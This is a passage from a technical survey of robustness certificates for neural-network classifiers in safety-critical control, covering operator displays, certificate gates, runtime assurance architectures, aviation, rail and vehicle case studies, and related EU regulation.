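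IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes the network as a decision-support tool that picks out a few critical scenarios, which the operator then studies with conventional software. The operator remains responsible for the final decision. If the network wrongly flags a secure scenario, the operator loses some time. Labeling an insecure scenario "secure" is more dangerous, because nobody may look at it again. Operators could reduce this risk by also simulating a random sample of the scenarios certified as secure.

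Chatzivasileiadis's later work still concentrates on the methods. CORDIS's *Verified physics-aware machine learning to transform non-linear power system stability and optimization*, a progress report on his EU-funded project up to April 2025, describes adapting the α,β-CROWN verifier to power-system optimisation. It reports that no method could yet verify networks for systems governed by differential equations, which describe how a grid behaves in the moments after a fault. It mentions no trials with operators.

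### Giving a radius a meaning

Operators can read the rectangle on the grid diagram because its sides are in megawatts. Most certifiers instead return a single number in the units of the network's scaled inputs, which means little without context. For example, Cullen and colleagues point out that if a certificate has a radius of 2, all the samples in a dataset might lie within that distance of the input, or none might. Several methods can supply this context.

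**Physical units.** If engineers divided each input by a scale sᵢ before training, an ℓ∞ radius r allows input i to change by up to r · sᵢ in its original unit, even while the other inputs vary within their own limits. An ℓ2 radius allows the same change in any one input only if the others stay fixed. Listing the limits side by side, as if all the inputs could reach them at once, would overstate an ℓ2 certificate.

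If each of d sensor inputs has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of τ√d. The ratio r / (τ√d) shows how large the certified radius r is relative to typical noise. If τ is 0.2 for both readings of the two-sensor classifier, the typical length is 0.28 and the radius of 1 is 3.5 times as large. With two inputs, the probability that the noise's length exceeds r is exp(−r² / (2τ²)), or about four in a million in this example.

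*When Certificates Fail* (2026), a paper on devices that decode nerve signals, points out that a perturbation may correspond to the failure of a whole channel as well as to noise. It reports that a certificate can pass while the device fails at its task, and recommends publishing other test results alongside the certificate. An operator's display could likewise show sensor faults next to the certificate, since a faulty sensor may invalidate the assumed noise level.

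**Distance to typical inputs.** A radius of 1 covers more than half the distance to a "blocked" reading that is 1.8 away, but only 2% of the distance to one that is 50 away. Engineers can make this comparison using labelled data and store typical values for each class. They can also use it to spot suspiciously large radii, such as one that extends past known examples of another class.

Expressing a number in familiar terms may improve understanding without improving decisions. He et al. used analogies to explain the stated accuracy of an AI system that predicted loan outcomes. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but they did not lead people to rely on the system appropriately. He et al. suggest that people overestimated their own ability at the task. Designers should therefore test what decisions people make with a display, as well as whether they can explain the number.

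### A sample display record

The following record is an illustration with invented values. It continues the example with two generators.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | "secure" |
| Current operating point | A: 120 MW, B: 40 MW |
| Range with the same prediction | A above 108 and below 132 MW, B above 35.2 and below 44.8 MW, in any combination |
| Largest expected measurement error | A: 5 MW, B: 2 MW |
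| Room to spare | range is 2.4 times the expected error |
| Nearest change to "not secure" | A: 132 MW, B: 44.8 MW |
| Method | exact search, exact arithmetic assumed |
| Valid for | model version 12, this operating point |
| Not guaranteed | "This certificate does not show that the grid is secure. It shows that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the range above." |

An operator under time pressure needs only the prediction, the range, the expected error and the last line. The other fields are for the engineer who later investigates an incident.

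The last line belongs on the main screen, even though its wording never changes. Operators may stop noticing it, so training should include cases in which a certified prediction was wrong because the network's output was wrong throughout the certified region.

### What a robustness proof relies on

A certificate gives no reason why the prediction is stable. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method to find out which parts of an image a proof depends on. It works on proofs from certifiers that compute bounds layer by layer:

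1. **Collect ranges.** For each unit in the last hidden layer, the method records the range of values the unit can take when the input changes by up to ε.
2. **Rank the units.** It multiplies each unit's largest possible value by the weight that connects the unit to the margin. A large product suggests that the proof depends on this unit.
3. **Remove units.** It keeps the higher-ranked half and checks whether the proof still works. If so, it discards the other half. If not, it keeps the higher-ranked half for good and searches the rest for the units still needed.
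4. **Draw a map.** For an important unit, it averages over random inputs within ε how strongly each pixel affects the unit's value. The result is an image in which the influential pixels stand out.

A few units were usually enough. The table shows the results at an ℓ∞ size of 0.02 for networks that classify handwritten digits. The last column describes the map for the highest-ranked unit.

| Training | Units in the layer | Average number kept | Pixels that influence the top unit |
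|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 2.2 | parts of the digit and of the background |
| On adversarial examples | 1,000 | 5.6 | mostly the digit |
| For certification | 128 | 5.8 | little background, but parts of the digit are missing too |
| On both | 250 | 7.4 | mostly the digit, with more of it than after training for certification |

The proofs for the standard network were valid although they relied partly on background pixels, which are irrelevant to the digit shown. A stable prediction can therefore depend on the wrong features. For instance, if every "secure" example in a training set came from the same season, a grid classifier might learn to recognise the season, and a certificate would not reveal this.

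Banerjee and colleagues judged the maps by eye, using selected images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects, so the last column is a qualitative impression. The results did not depend much on the certifier. For the digit networks with robust training, two certifiers agreed on the top unit in at least 99.8% of proofs. Removing units changes the network, so the shortened proof indicates what the original proof relied on but does not certify the original network. The maps are also too ambiguous for an operator who has seconds to decide. Banerjee and colleagues propose the method for diagnosing networks during development, which is its best use.

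### Wording and access

Cullen and colleagues think anyone who presents a certificate should state the type of attack, the size of the perturbation and the kind of data it covers, and should avoid suggesting blanket protection. They worry about the word "guarantee", especially when the audience has no technical background.

Research on earlier seals gives some support to this concern. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of a seal for online shops that covered only a shop's business and security practices. Customers who saw it also expected better products. An operator could similarly take "certified" to mean "correct". A phrase such as "answer unchanged for measurement errors up to 5 MW" is harder to misread in this way than "certified robust".

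*Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper by Cullen and colleagues, shows that an attacker who has access to certificates can use them to find smaller adversarial perturbations. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A control-room operator normally has such access, while a customer who uses the classifier over the internet does not. The restriction should also cover logs and automatic reports, which may reach more people than the operator's screen.

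Restricting access should not reduce the explanation that operators receive. Cullen and colleagues also ask how the rest of an organisation's security process should use a radius. They accept that radii might help to rank cases by risk, but note that no theory supports such a ranking. An operator could use the ranking to decide which predictions to check first, as long as a large radius never exempts a prediction from checking.

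### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act does not require robustness certificates, but Article 14 affects how a supplier might use them, because a certificate display that operators mistake for proof that a prediction is correct would make effective oversight harder.

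Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. A supplier could include a certificate in its evidence, but the article does not prescribe a method or a minimum radius. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, so both articles could apply to a grid classifier.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Suppliers need to check which date now applies to their type of system.

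ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulation refers to it. Because it is written for people who assess networks, it does not specify what an operator should see on the screen.

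## Using a certificate to release or block a command

Unlike an operator, who can weigh a certificate against other evidence, a gate applies a fixed rule. It releases a command if the certified radius is at least the disturbance bound ε and blocks it otherwise. The guarantee behind this rule is easy to derive, but there is little evidence from control systems, and most of it comes from simulations. Several of the systems studied use checks other than robustness certificates.

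### The gate rule

For each input, the system goes through these steps:

1. The classifier receives an input x′ and predicts a class, such as "clear".
2. A table fixed at design time links this class to a command, such as "proceed".
3. The certifier computes a certified radius r at x′.
4. If r is at least ε, the gate sends the command to the motors or brakes.
5. If r is smaller, or if the certifier misses its deadline, the gate blocks the command. A fallback controller then acts, or a person decides.

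The two-sensor classifier predicts "clear" at the readings (1, 0.5) with a radius of 1, so the gate releases "proceed" if ε is 0.4 and blocks it if ε is 1.2. A radius exactly equal to ε covers only disturbances smaller than ε, so designers should set ε slightly above the largest disturbance they expect.

### What the rule guarantees

Let the unaltered input x be less than ε from the received input x′. If the gate releases a command, the certificate at x′ also covers x, so the network assigns both inputs the same class. An attacker limited to changes smaller than ε therefore cannot get a command released on a class that the network would not have assigned to the unaltered input.

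The attacker may still obtain a release that the gate would otherwise have blocked. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the unaltered readings are classified as "clear" with a radius of 0.5. If the attacker moves them 0.4 further from the decision boundary, the radius rises to 0.9 and the gate releases "proceed". The class is unchanged, but the radius of the unaltered readings was below the required 0.6.

A stricter threshold rules this out for a Lipschitz certifier with global constants. For each competing class j, the margin changes by at most Lⱼ per unit of distance, so

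margin over j at x ≥ margin over j at x′ − Lⱼ · s.

Dividing by Lⱼ and taking the smallest quotient over all competing classes gives

r(x) ≥ r(x′) − s.

If the radius at the received input is at least 2ε, the radius at the unaltered input is therefore more than 2ε − ε = ε, so the unaltered input would also have passed the gate. A designer could release commands at ε and log every release with a radius between ε and 2ε, since an attacker could have caused only those releases in this way.

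This argument does not hold for every certifier. The true robustness radius also falls by no more than s, but a computed radius can fall by more, because linear bounds may be tight at one input and loose at a nearby one, and a radius computed by random sampling varies from run to run.

The rule does not protect against unwanted blocks. An attacker can hold the machine in its fallback for as long as they keep causing abstentions.

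### The Simplex architecture

The gate is a variant of the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. Simplex combines a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one, and switches to the simpler one when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for the run-time layer of its research agenda for machines that contain large AI models.

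A conventional Simplex switch monitors the physical state, such as the distance to another aircraft, and hands control to the verified controller while that controller can still recover. A certificate gate monitors only the stability of a classification. It may release a command that leads into an obstacle if the classifier's error about the obstacle is stable, and it may block a command when there is no danger. A complete design therefore also needs a check on the physical state. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when it connects to the requirements of the whole system.

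### A run-time check for taxiing aircraft

The most detailed figures on how a run-time check affects a control system come from TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled the system with a table of probabilities in place of the camera and the network. For each true position, the table gives the share of test images on which TaxiNet produced each estimate. They used this model to compute the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns by more than 35°.

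The check uses rules extracted from the network. A program searched 5,554 images for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5°. If a new image matches one of the selected patterns, it fails the check and the system takes another picture. After ten failures in a row, the system aborts.

Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. When TaxiNet's estimates were sorted into coarse classes, heading was correct for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. Position was correct for 62% and 66%, respectively.

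Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting failure probabilities but do not list them. The other probabilities in their paper are enough to calculate the values for the first few control steps by hand. The table assumes the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

| Failure | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Turned too far within two steps | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |

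The check cut the computed risk by more than half, but the remaining risk is far too high for an aircraft in service. The calculation also assumes that the test images are representative and that each picture has a 17.9% chance of failing, regardless of whether the previous one failed. Under that assumption, ten pictures in a row would fail about three times in 100 million, but low sun could easily make ten in a row fail.

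The rules guarantee nothing about new images. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking local robustness instead, if the check is fast enough. They could not use existing tools for this because TaxiNet returns numbers instead of classes, contains units other than ReLUs, and came without its training data. The study therefore supports checking predictions before acting on them, but it does not show how well robustness certificates would work as that check.

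### Certificates as an input to the controller

SafeSCAD, a University of York project, concerns cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a network that uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating and vehicle data to predict whether the driver would respond, how quickly and how well. If the driver seems inattentive, a controller issues alerts or slows the car. As a last resort, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping.

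SafeSCAD's designers planned to verify whole regions of inputs in advance instead of certifying each input as it arrives. Grese and Pasareanu describe the method in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. A program groups data points with the same label, and a formal verifier finds a radius around the centre of each group within which the predicted class stays the same. The running system then only has to measure distances to the stored centres. If an input is 0.5 from the centre of a region with radius 1.5, its certified radius is at least 1. If an input lay outside all verified regions, SafeSCAD was to assume that the driver was less attentive than the network predicted. This part was still under development in 2021.

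The project later used a method called DeepDECS. According to the University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, traditional verification could not give safety guarantees for systems that combine conventional software with neural networks. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) applies up to two checks to each prediction. One tests whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. The other is the Lipschitz check from globally robust networks, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05.

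In DeepDECS, engineers first run the checks on a labelled test set and record how often the network is right for each combination of results. A search program then uses these rates to look for controllers that meet the system's requirements. This is more flexible than a rule that blocks commands based on uncertified predictions, because the controller can still act on such a prediction while treating it as less reliable.

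In one simulated task, a robot had to decide at each waypoint whether to proceed or wait for another moving object. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network correctly predicted this for 95% of the inputs that passed the confidence check and 50% of those that failed it. The robustness check produced slightly better controllers than the confidence check in this task, but much worse ones in the driver task. Using both checks gave the best results in both tasks, by a small margin.

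DeepDECS uses a certificate as statistical evidence that a prediction is correct, so its guarantees hold only if the test data resemble the inputs in service. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) illustrates the effect of a mismatch on a similar robot, whose controller relied on unchecked predictions. In the paper's worked example, a shift in the inputs lowered the computed probability of avoiding a collision from 93.51% to 78.78%. In one set of simulations, the controller without retraining averaged 78.6%, below the 81.2% achieved by guessing at random.

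### Certified Control for trains

In an approach called Certified Control, a "certificate" is the evidence for a decision. An AI component passes it to a small checker, and the system acts on the decision only if the checker accepts the evidence. The checker is far simpler than the AI, so engineers can verify it with established methods.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on a simulated train in a shunting yard. A neural network detects signals in camera images and cuts out the part of the image where it detects each one. The checker then uses conventional image processing, such as detecting outlines, to test whether the cut-out shows the features of that signal.

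The researchers also tried a safety shield, which accepts signals only at known positions and stops the train if the network finds no signal where one should be. They ran 500 simulations of each combination and measured distance in the simulation's own units.

| Protection | Safe runs | Average distance | False detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 |
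| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 |
| Shield and checker, stop signals exempt | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 |

Without protection, the network reported a nonexistent stop signal almost at once and the train halted, which was safe but useless. The checker rejected every false detection, but adding it to the shield made the train less safe because it also rejected detections of real stop signals. In some runs, a signal changed from "proceed" back to "stop" and the network detected the change, but the checker rejected the detection and the train passed the signal.

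The images came from videos and the network was far from perfect, so the percentages are weak evidence about real trains. But any gate can fail for the same reason, because rejecting a "stop" has the same effect as releasing a "proceed". A gate should therefore let "stop" through without a certificate.

These systems establish different things when an input passes the check:

| System | Check | What a pass establishes |
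|---|---|---|
| Certificate gate | radius of at least ε | the unaltered input has the same class |
| TaxiNet | no match with known error patterns | fewer errors on test images, but no proof |
| SafeSCAD, as planned | input in a verified region | the class is the same throughout the region |
| DeepDECS | certificate at 0.05, high confidence, or both | with the certificate, the same class within 0.05; for either check, a measured error rate |
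| Certified Control | expected features in the image | the object has the features tested |

Only the train checker examines evidence that the predicted class is correct. An object with the right outline could still fool it.

### Certifying only the class that triggers a release

If a machine can move only when the network predicts "clear", only that prediction needs a certificate. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, by Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, presents a classifier for problems like this, where only one "sensitive" class needs certifying. It was intended for tasks like spam filtering, where attackers try to pass spam off as normal mail but never the reverse.

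The classifier has two parts. A simple function φ transforms the input, and a network g turns the result into a score. A positive score means the sensitive class. Training restricts g to convex functions, which curve upward like a bowl and never fall below any of their tangents. The tangent at the current input therefore gives a lower limit on the score everywhere, and the score stays positive for every perturbation smaller than

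r = g(φ(x)) / (L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖).

L is the Lipschitz constant of φ, and ∇g is the slope of g. The size of ∇g depends on the norm in the same way as for a linear classifier. For example, with a single input and no transformation, let g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The score reaches zero at x = 1, a distance of 2 from x = 3.

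The certifier needs only the score and the slope at one input, with no random sampling or search. Pfrommer and colleagues report radii comparable to those of the best earlier methods on malware and on pairs of image classes, with much less computation. They did not test the classifier in a control system.

The sensitive class depends on whether the certificate is computed on the unaltered input or the received one. A spam filter's designer certifies "spam" on unaltered messages, to prove that small changes cannot disguise them. A gate has only the received input, so it certifies "clear", to prove that the unaltered input would not have been classified as "blocked". Both certificates rule out attacks in which a small change gets an input accepted that would otherwise have been rejected.

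Lowering the classifier's threshold for "clear" enlarges the radius of every "clear" prediction. If the threshold is low enough, the classifier labels every path "clear" with an infinite radius. Designers therefore have to measure how often it labels blocked paths "clear" before they choose the threshold.

For classifiers with many classes, Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, a proof that no input within the radius is assigned one particular class. A gate could use it when several classes lead to the same command, because it would only need to rule out the classes that lead to a different command.

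### Delay, false blocks and accumulated error

**Delay.** In DeepDECS, the checks took between 0.2 and 110.2 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop. Calinescu and colleagues consider this acceptable for monitoring drivers, because the relevant regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. A system that makes ten decisions a second has only 100 milliseconds for each, so the slowest combination of checks would miss every deadline. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.7 metres in 110 milliseconds, so the certified image would be slightly out of date when the check finished.

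**False blocks.** LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 imply that a gate with ε = 0.14 would block about 14% of the network's correct predictions. Requiring 2ε would raise this to 31%. Similarly, TaxiNet predicted the right heading class for 42% of the images that failed its check.

Retrying with a new image can reduce false blocks with brief causes, such as a passing reflection. It does not help when the scene is hard to classify from every angle.

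A system that makes ten decisions a second issues up to 36,000 certificates an hour. With randomized smoothing at the usual error probability of 0.001 per certificate, up to 36 of these are false on average. A false certificate causes a wrong release only if the true radius is below ε and a disturbance moves the input across the decision boundary.

Keeping the expected number of false certificates to at most one in 1,000 hours would require an error probability of about 0.00000003. With 100,000 samples, this would only slightly reduce the largest possible radius, but for a controller with time for just 90 samples, that radius would fall from 0.72 to 0.47 at σ = 0.5. Lipschitz certifiers and formal verification do not accumulate sampling error.

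### When the fallback is unsafe

Blocking a command makes a system safer only if the fallback is safe at that moment. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A safety filter adjusts the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A separate monitor switches the experimental controls off if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

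Their method distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Each has a counterpart in a certificate gate:

- **Wrong situation.** The gate blocks "proceed" on a level crossing, and the fallback stops the vehicle on the tracks.
- **Missing action.** The classifier is stably wrong, so the gate releases the command and the fallback never acts.
- **Wrong time.** The certifier takes so long that the fallback can no longer avoid a collision.
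- **Wrong duration.** The radius hovers around ε, and control switches back and forth several times a second.

For the last problem, Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which leave the fallback in control until the system meets stated conditions.

They also point out that a state can be safe now and still lead to an unavoidable accident. If an aircraft is at the minimum permitted distance from another and closing fast, no controller may be able to prevent a collision. A Simplex switch can hand over control before the system reaches such a state. A certificate gate may block at any moment, including one that an attacker has chosen, so the fallback must work from every state the system can reach. Before releasing a command, the system must therefore also check that the fallback can still recover afterwards.

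A person is slow to take over when the system blocks a command. Calinescu and colleagues note in the SafeSCAD paper that people find it extremely difficult to stay attentive while overseeing an automated system. A UK consultation proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to recover before the car performs its minimum-risk manoeuvre. That manoeuvre can mean stopping in a motorway lane, so frequent false blocks would also be dangerous.

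### When a safety argument can rest on the gate alone

Engineers want to replace or retrain a neural controller without repeating the whole safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a gate makes this possible. They call a command viable if it keeps the system within its safety requirements and leaves the fallback able to take over.

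Testing each proposed command separately is not enough if the controller can keep submitting commands. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, a controller that submits ten unsafe commands has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of getting at least one accepted. With 50 unsafe commands, the probability is about 92%. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even if the controller is not malicious.

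Wan and colleagues instead require the gate to determine a set of permitted commands before it considers any proposal. The safety argument can then rest on the gate and the fallback, whatever the controller does, under three conditions:

- The permitted set contains no unsafe command, except with a known small probability.
- The controller has no other route to the motors or brakes. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence would break this condition.
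- Engineers have certified the fallback separately, for every situation in which it may have to take over.

If the gate computes the set without random sampling, the probability of violating a safety requirement during a mission is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range of possible states the gate uses, and η is the risk left over from the design-time proof. Simplex is the special case in which the gate has the exact state, so Γ is zero and the bound is η.

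A robustness certificate does not meet the first condition, because it proves that a class is stable, not that the resulting command is safe. Engineers also cannot freely replace the classifier, because the gate depends on it to recognise the situation. The safety argument has to include evidence of the classifier's accuracy, and engineers have to gather that evidence again if they retrain the classifier.

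Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no gate can overcome. Suppose a command is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and the sensors produce similar data in both. Let a be the probability that the gate permits an unsafe command in the second situation, b the probability that it blocks the safe command in the first, and δ the total variation distance between the two distributions of sensor data, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then

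a + b + δ ≥ 1.

If fog makes a clear path and an obstructed path nearly indistinguishable (δ = 0.1), a gate that permits an unsafe command at most 1% of the time must block the safe one at least 89% of the time. A sensor that detects obstacles through fog can lower that minimum, but a better certificate cannot.

### Aviation guidance and deployed systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021. It covered level 1 applications, in which the system assists a person, so it was not written for a gate that acts on its own. EASA has since extended the guidance, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. It is unclear whether the guidance or the standard accepts robustness certificates as safety evidence, so anyone who wants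 to use a certificate gate this way needs to check the current versions of both.

It is also unclear whether any deployed system uses robustness certificates to release or block commands. DeepDECS comes closest among the systems described here, but its developers tested it only in simulation.

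## Controllers that accept a certified set of predictions

One approach is to certify that the prediction stays within a set or range, and to design a controller that is safe for everything in it. A gate that instead releases a command only if the predicted class is certified can block a safe command, for example when a disturbance changes "dry road" to "wet road" and the car would merely slow down. It can also release an unsafe command, because a classifier may label an icy road "dry" on both the clean and the altered image, and the car may then skid.

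*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for a car that uses a camera to judge how slippery the road is. The image determines a range for the cornering stiffness, which is the sideways force a tyre produces per radian of slip. On asphalt, the range is 80,000 to 120,000 N/rad in sunshine, 60,000 to 80,000 in light rain, 40,000 to 60,000 in heavy rain and 20,000 to 40,000 in snow. The controller chooses the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable for every stiffness in the range.

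### Safe label sets

Yang and colleagues count a prediction as safe if it would make the car at least as cautious as the correct label would. The weather labels, in order of increasing caution, are "sunny", "light rain", "heavy rain" and "snow", so only a label earlier than the correct one is unsafe. In heavy rain, for example, predicting "snow" is safe, but predicting "light rain" or "sunny" is not.

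The researchers use randomized smoothing, but in the usual radius formula they replace the runner-up class with the most frequent class outside the predicted class's safe set. This gives an ℓ2 radius within which the prediction stays in the safe set.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of an image give "light rain" 50% of the time, "heavy rain" 40% and "sunny" 10%. The ordinary radius is 0.06, because "heavy rain" is almost as common as "light rain". The radius for staying in the safe set is 0.32, because only "sunny" is unsafe for this image. For an image classified as "sunny", no prediction is unsafe, so the radius is unlimited.

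These radii are measured from the unaltered image, but a running system has only the received one. If the received image is classified as "light rain", the danger is that the unaltered image would have been classified as "heavy rain" or "snow", so the certifier must exclude those two classes instead of "sunny". With the same votes on the received image, the radius falls back to 0.06.

The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the range given to the controller contains the true stiffness. If a perturbation changes the prediction from "sunny" to "snow", the controller receives 20,000 to 40,000 although the true value is at least 80,000. Driving slowly on a road with good grip is probably harmless, but the designers must either prove that the controller remains stable in this case or give it the combined range of all the classes that the certificate cannot exclude.

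### Certified intervals for regression

A network can also predict the stiffness directly, as a number. Yang and colleagues then use the median prediction over many noisy copies of the image. Chiang and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, this median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original image's noisy predictions. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

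The median can be wrong even without an attack, so the theorem assumes that the median on the unaltered image is within β of the true stiffness. The interval runs from the lower percentile or the median minus β, whichever is lower, to the upper percentile or the median plus β, whichever is higher. It contains the true stiffness and every median that an attacker limited to ε can produce.

This formula, too, uses the unaltered image, and applying it to the received image can fail. Suppose the received image has a median of 60,000 and percentiles of 50,000 and 70,000, and β is 5,000. The formula gives 50,000 to 70,000. But the unaltered image's median could be 50,000 and the true stiffness 45,000. A valid interval is still possible, because distance is symmetric and the percentiles of the received image also limit the median of the unaltered one. The designers only need to extend both ends by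 β:

(lower percentile of x′) − β to (upper percentile of x′) + β.

In the example, this gives 45,000 to 75,000.

### Perturbations of any size

Yang and colleagues' theorem holds for perturbations of any size ε, which they call surprising. However, the interval depends on ε, so the designers have to choose ε first, and the guarantee does not cover larger attacks. As ε grows, the interval approaches the network's full output range, until the image provides no information.

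Yang and colleagues report no results for different values of ε, so the following table uses invented results. It assumes σ is 0.5, β is 5,000, and the noisy predictions are normally distributed with a median of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. It also assumes the safe speed grows with the square root of the lowest stiffness in the interval.

| ε | Percentiles | Interval (N/rad) | Speed relative to ε = 0 |
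|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 55,000–65,000 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 31st and 69th | 50,000–70,000 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 16th and 84th | 45,000–75,000 | 90% |
| 1 | 2.3rd and 97.7th | 35,000–85,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.003rd and 99.997th | 15,000–105,000 | 52% |

At ε = 2.75, the lower end reaches zero and the car has to stop. Yang and colleagues' controller behaves similarly in the extreme case. Its design problem always has a solution because a speed of zero satisfies every condition. Extreme percentiles are also hard to estimate. At ε = 2, a certifier would need about 218,000 noisy copies to bound the lower percentile with 99.9% confidence.

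The assumption about β is harder to justify than the choice of ε. Yang and colleagues report the network's mean squared error, which does not bound the error on any single image. On an unfamiliar road surface, the true stiffness could lie outside the interval even without an attack.

### The vehicle experiments

The experiments used images from the Carla driving simulator and two collections of real driving images, RTK and RobotCar. One attack made the road appear to have more grip, so that the car would drive too fast. The table shows the results at the best noise level for the smoothed classifier and at σ = 0.5 for the smoothed regression. An instability of 0 means the car is stable, as it was with both ordinary networks when there was no attack.

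| | Carla | RTK | RobotCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ordinary classifier, no attack | 98.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy of ordinary classifier, attacked | 0% | 80% | 69% |
| Instability, ordinary classifier, attacked | 200 | 37.5 | 61.5 |
| Instability, smoothed classifier, attacked | 6.4 | 19.0 | 6.8 |
| Instability, ordinary regression, attacked | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Instability, smoothed regression, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
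| Speed, ordinary classifier, no attack | 29.42 | 28.45 | 28.46 |
| Speed, ordinary regression, no attack | 16.82 | 16.01 | 16.03 |
| Speed, smoothed regression, attacked | 16.79 | 15.93 | 15.99 |

Smoothed regression kept the car stable under attack and reduced its speed by less than 1%. However, both regression systems were more than 40% slower than the classifier, and the paper does not explain why. A second attack, designed to slow the car down, reduced the ordinary classifier's speed by 2% to 11%, while smoothing limited the loss to 3%.

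These results measure resistance to particular attacks and do not test the guarantee. Yang and colleagues give the attack size as 255 without naming a norm or a unit, so it is unclear how the attack size compares with the certified radii, which ranged from about 0.6 to 2.3. On Carla, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 increased the average radius from 0.61 to 2.26, but instability under attack also rose, from 6.4 to 25.

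### A fallback plan that does not need the camera

A certified interval is guaranteed only while the perturbation and the network's error stay within known limits, and heavy rain can push both past them. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller for this case in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

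1. **Error limit.** The designers decide how large an error in the estimated position is acceptable in normal operation.
2. **Recovery set.** They identify states in which the system can stay safe without the camera, such as a stopped aircraft or a drone that has landed in a field.
3. **Two plans.** At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only sensors that remain reliable and must reach the recovery set despite any acceptable error or disturbance. Both plans begin with the same command.
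4. **Monitor.** If a monitor detects that the camera's estimates have become unreliable, the controller carries out the fallback plan from the previous step.

Because the first commands are identical, the previous fallback plan is still valid when the alarm comes. The system therefore never enters a state from which its fallback cannot recover, a requirement that a simple certificate gate does not meet. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down and kept a landing site available on the near side until it found a plan that reached the far side.

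The monitor uses an anomaly score, which can be any number that tends to rise when images look unfamiliar. To set the alarm threshold, engineers record test runs with known positions and note the score at the first unacceptable error in each run. They choose the threshold so that only a share δ of these scores fall below it. If n runs contained such an error, the probability that the system stays within its safety limits for a whole run is at least

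1 − δ − 1/(n + 1).

A total risk of 5% therefore requires at least 20 recorded failures. The bound also assumes that conditions in service have the same distribution as in the test runs. If the distributions differ, the guaranteed probability falls by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions of data at the first failure, a distance engineers usually cannot measure.

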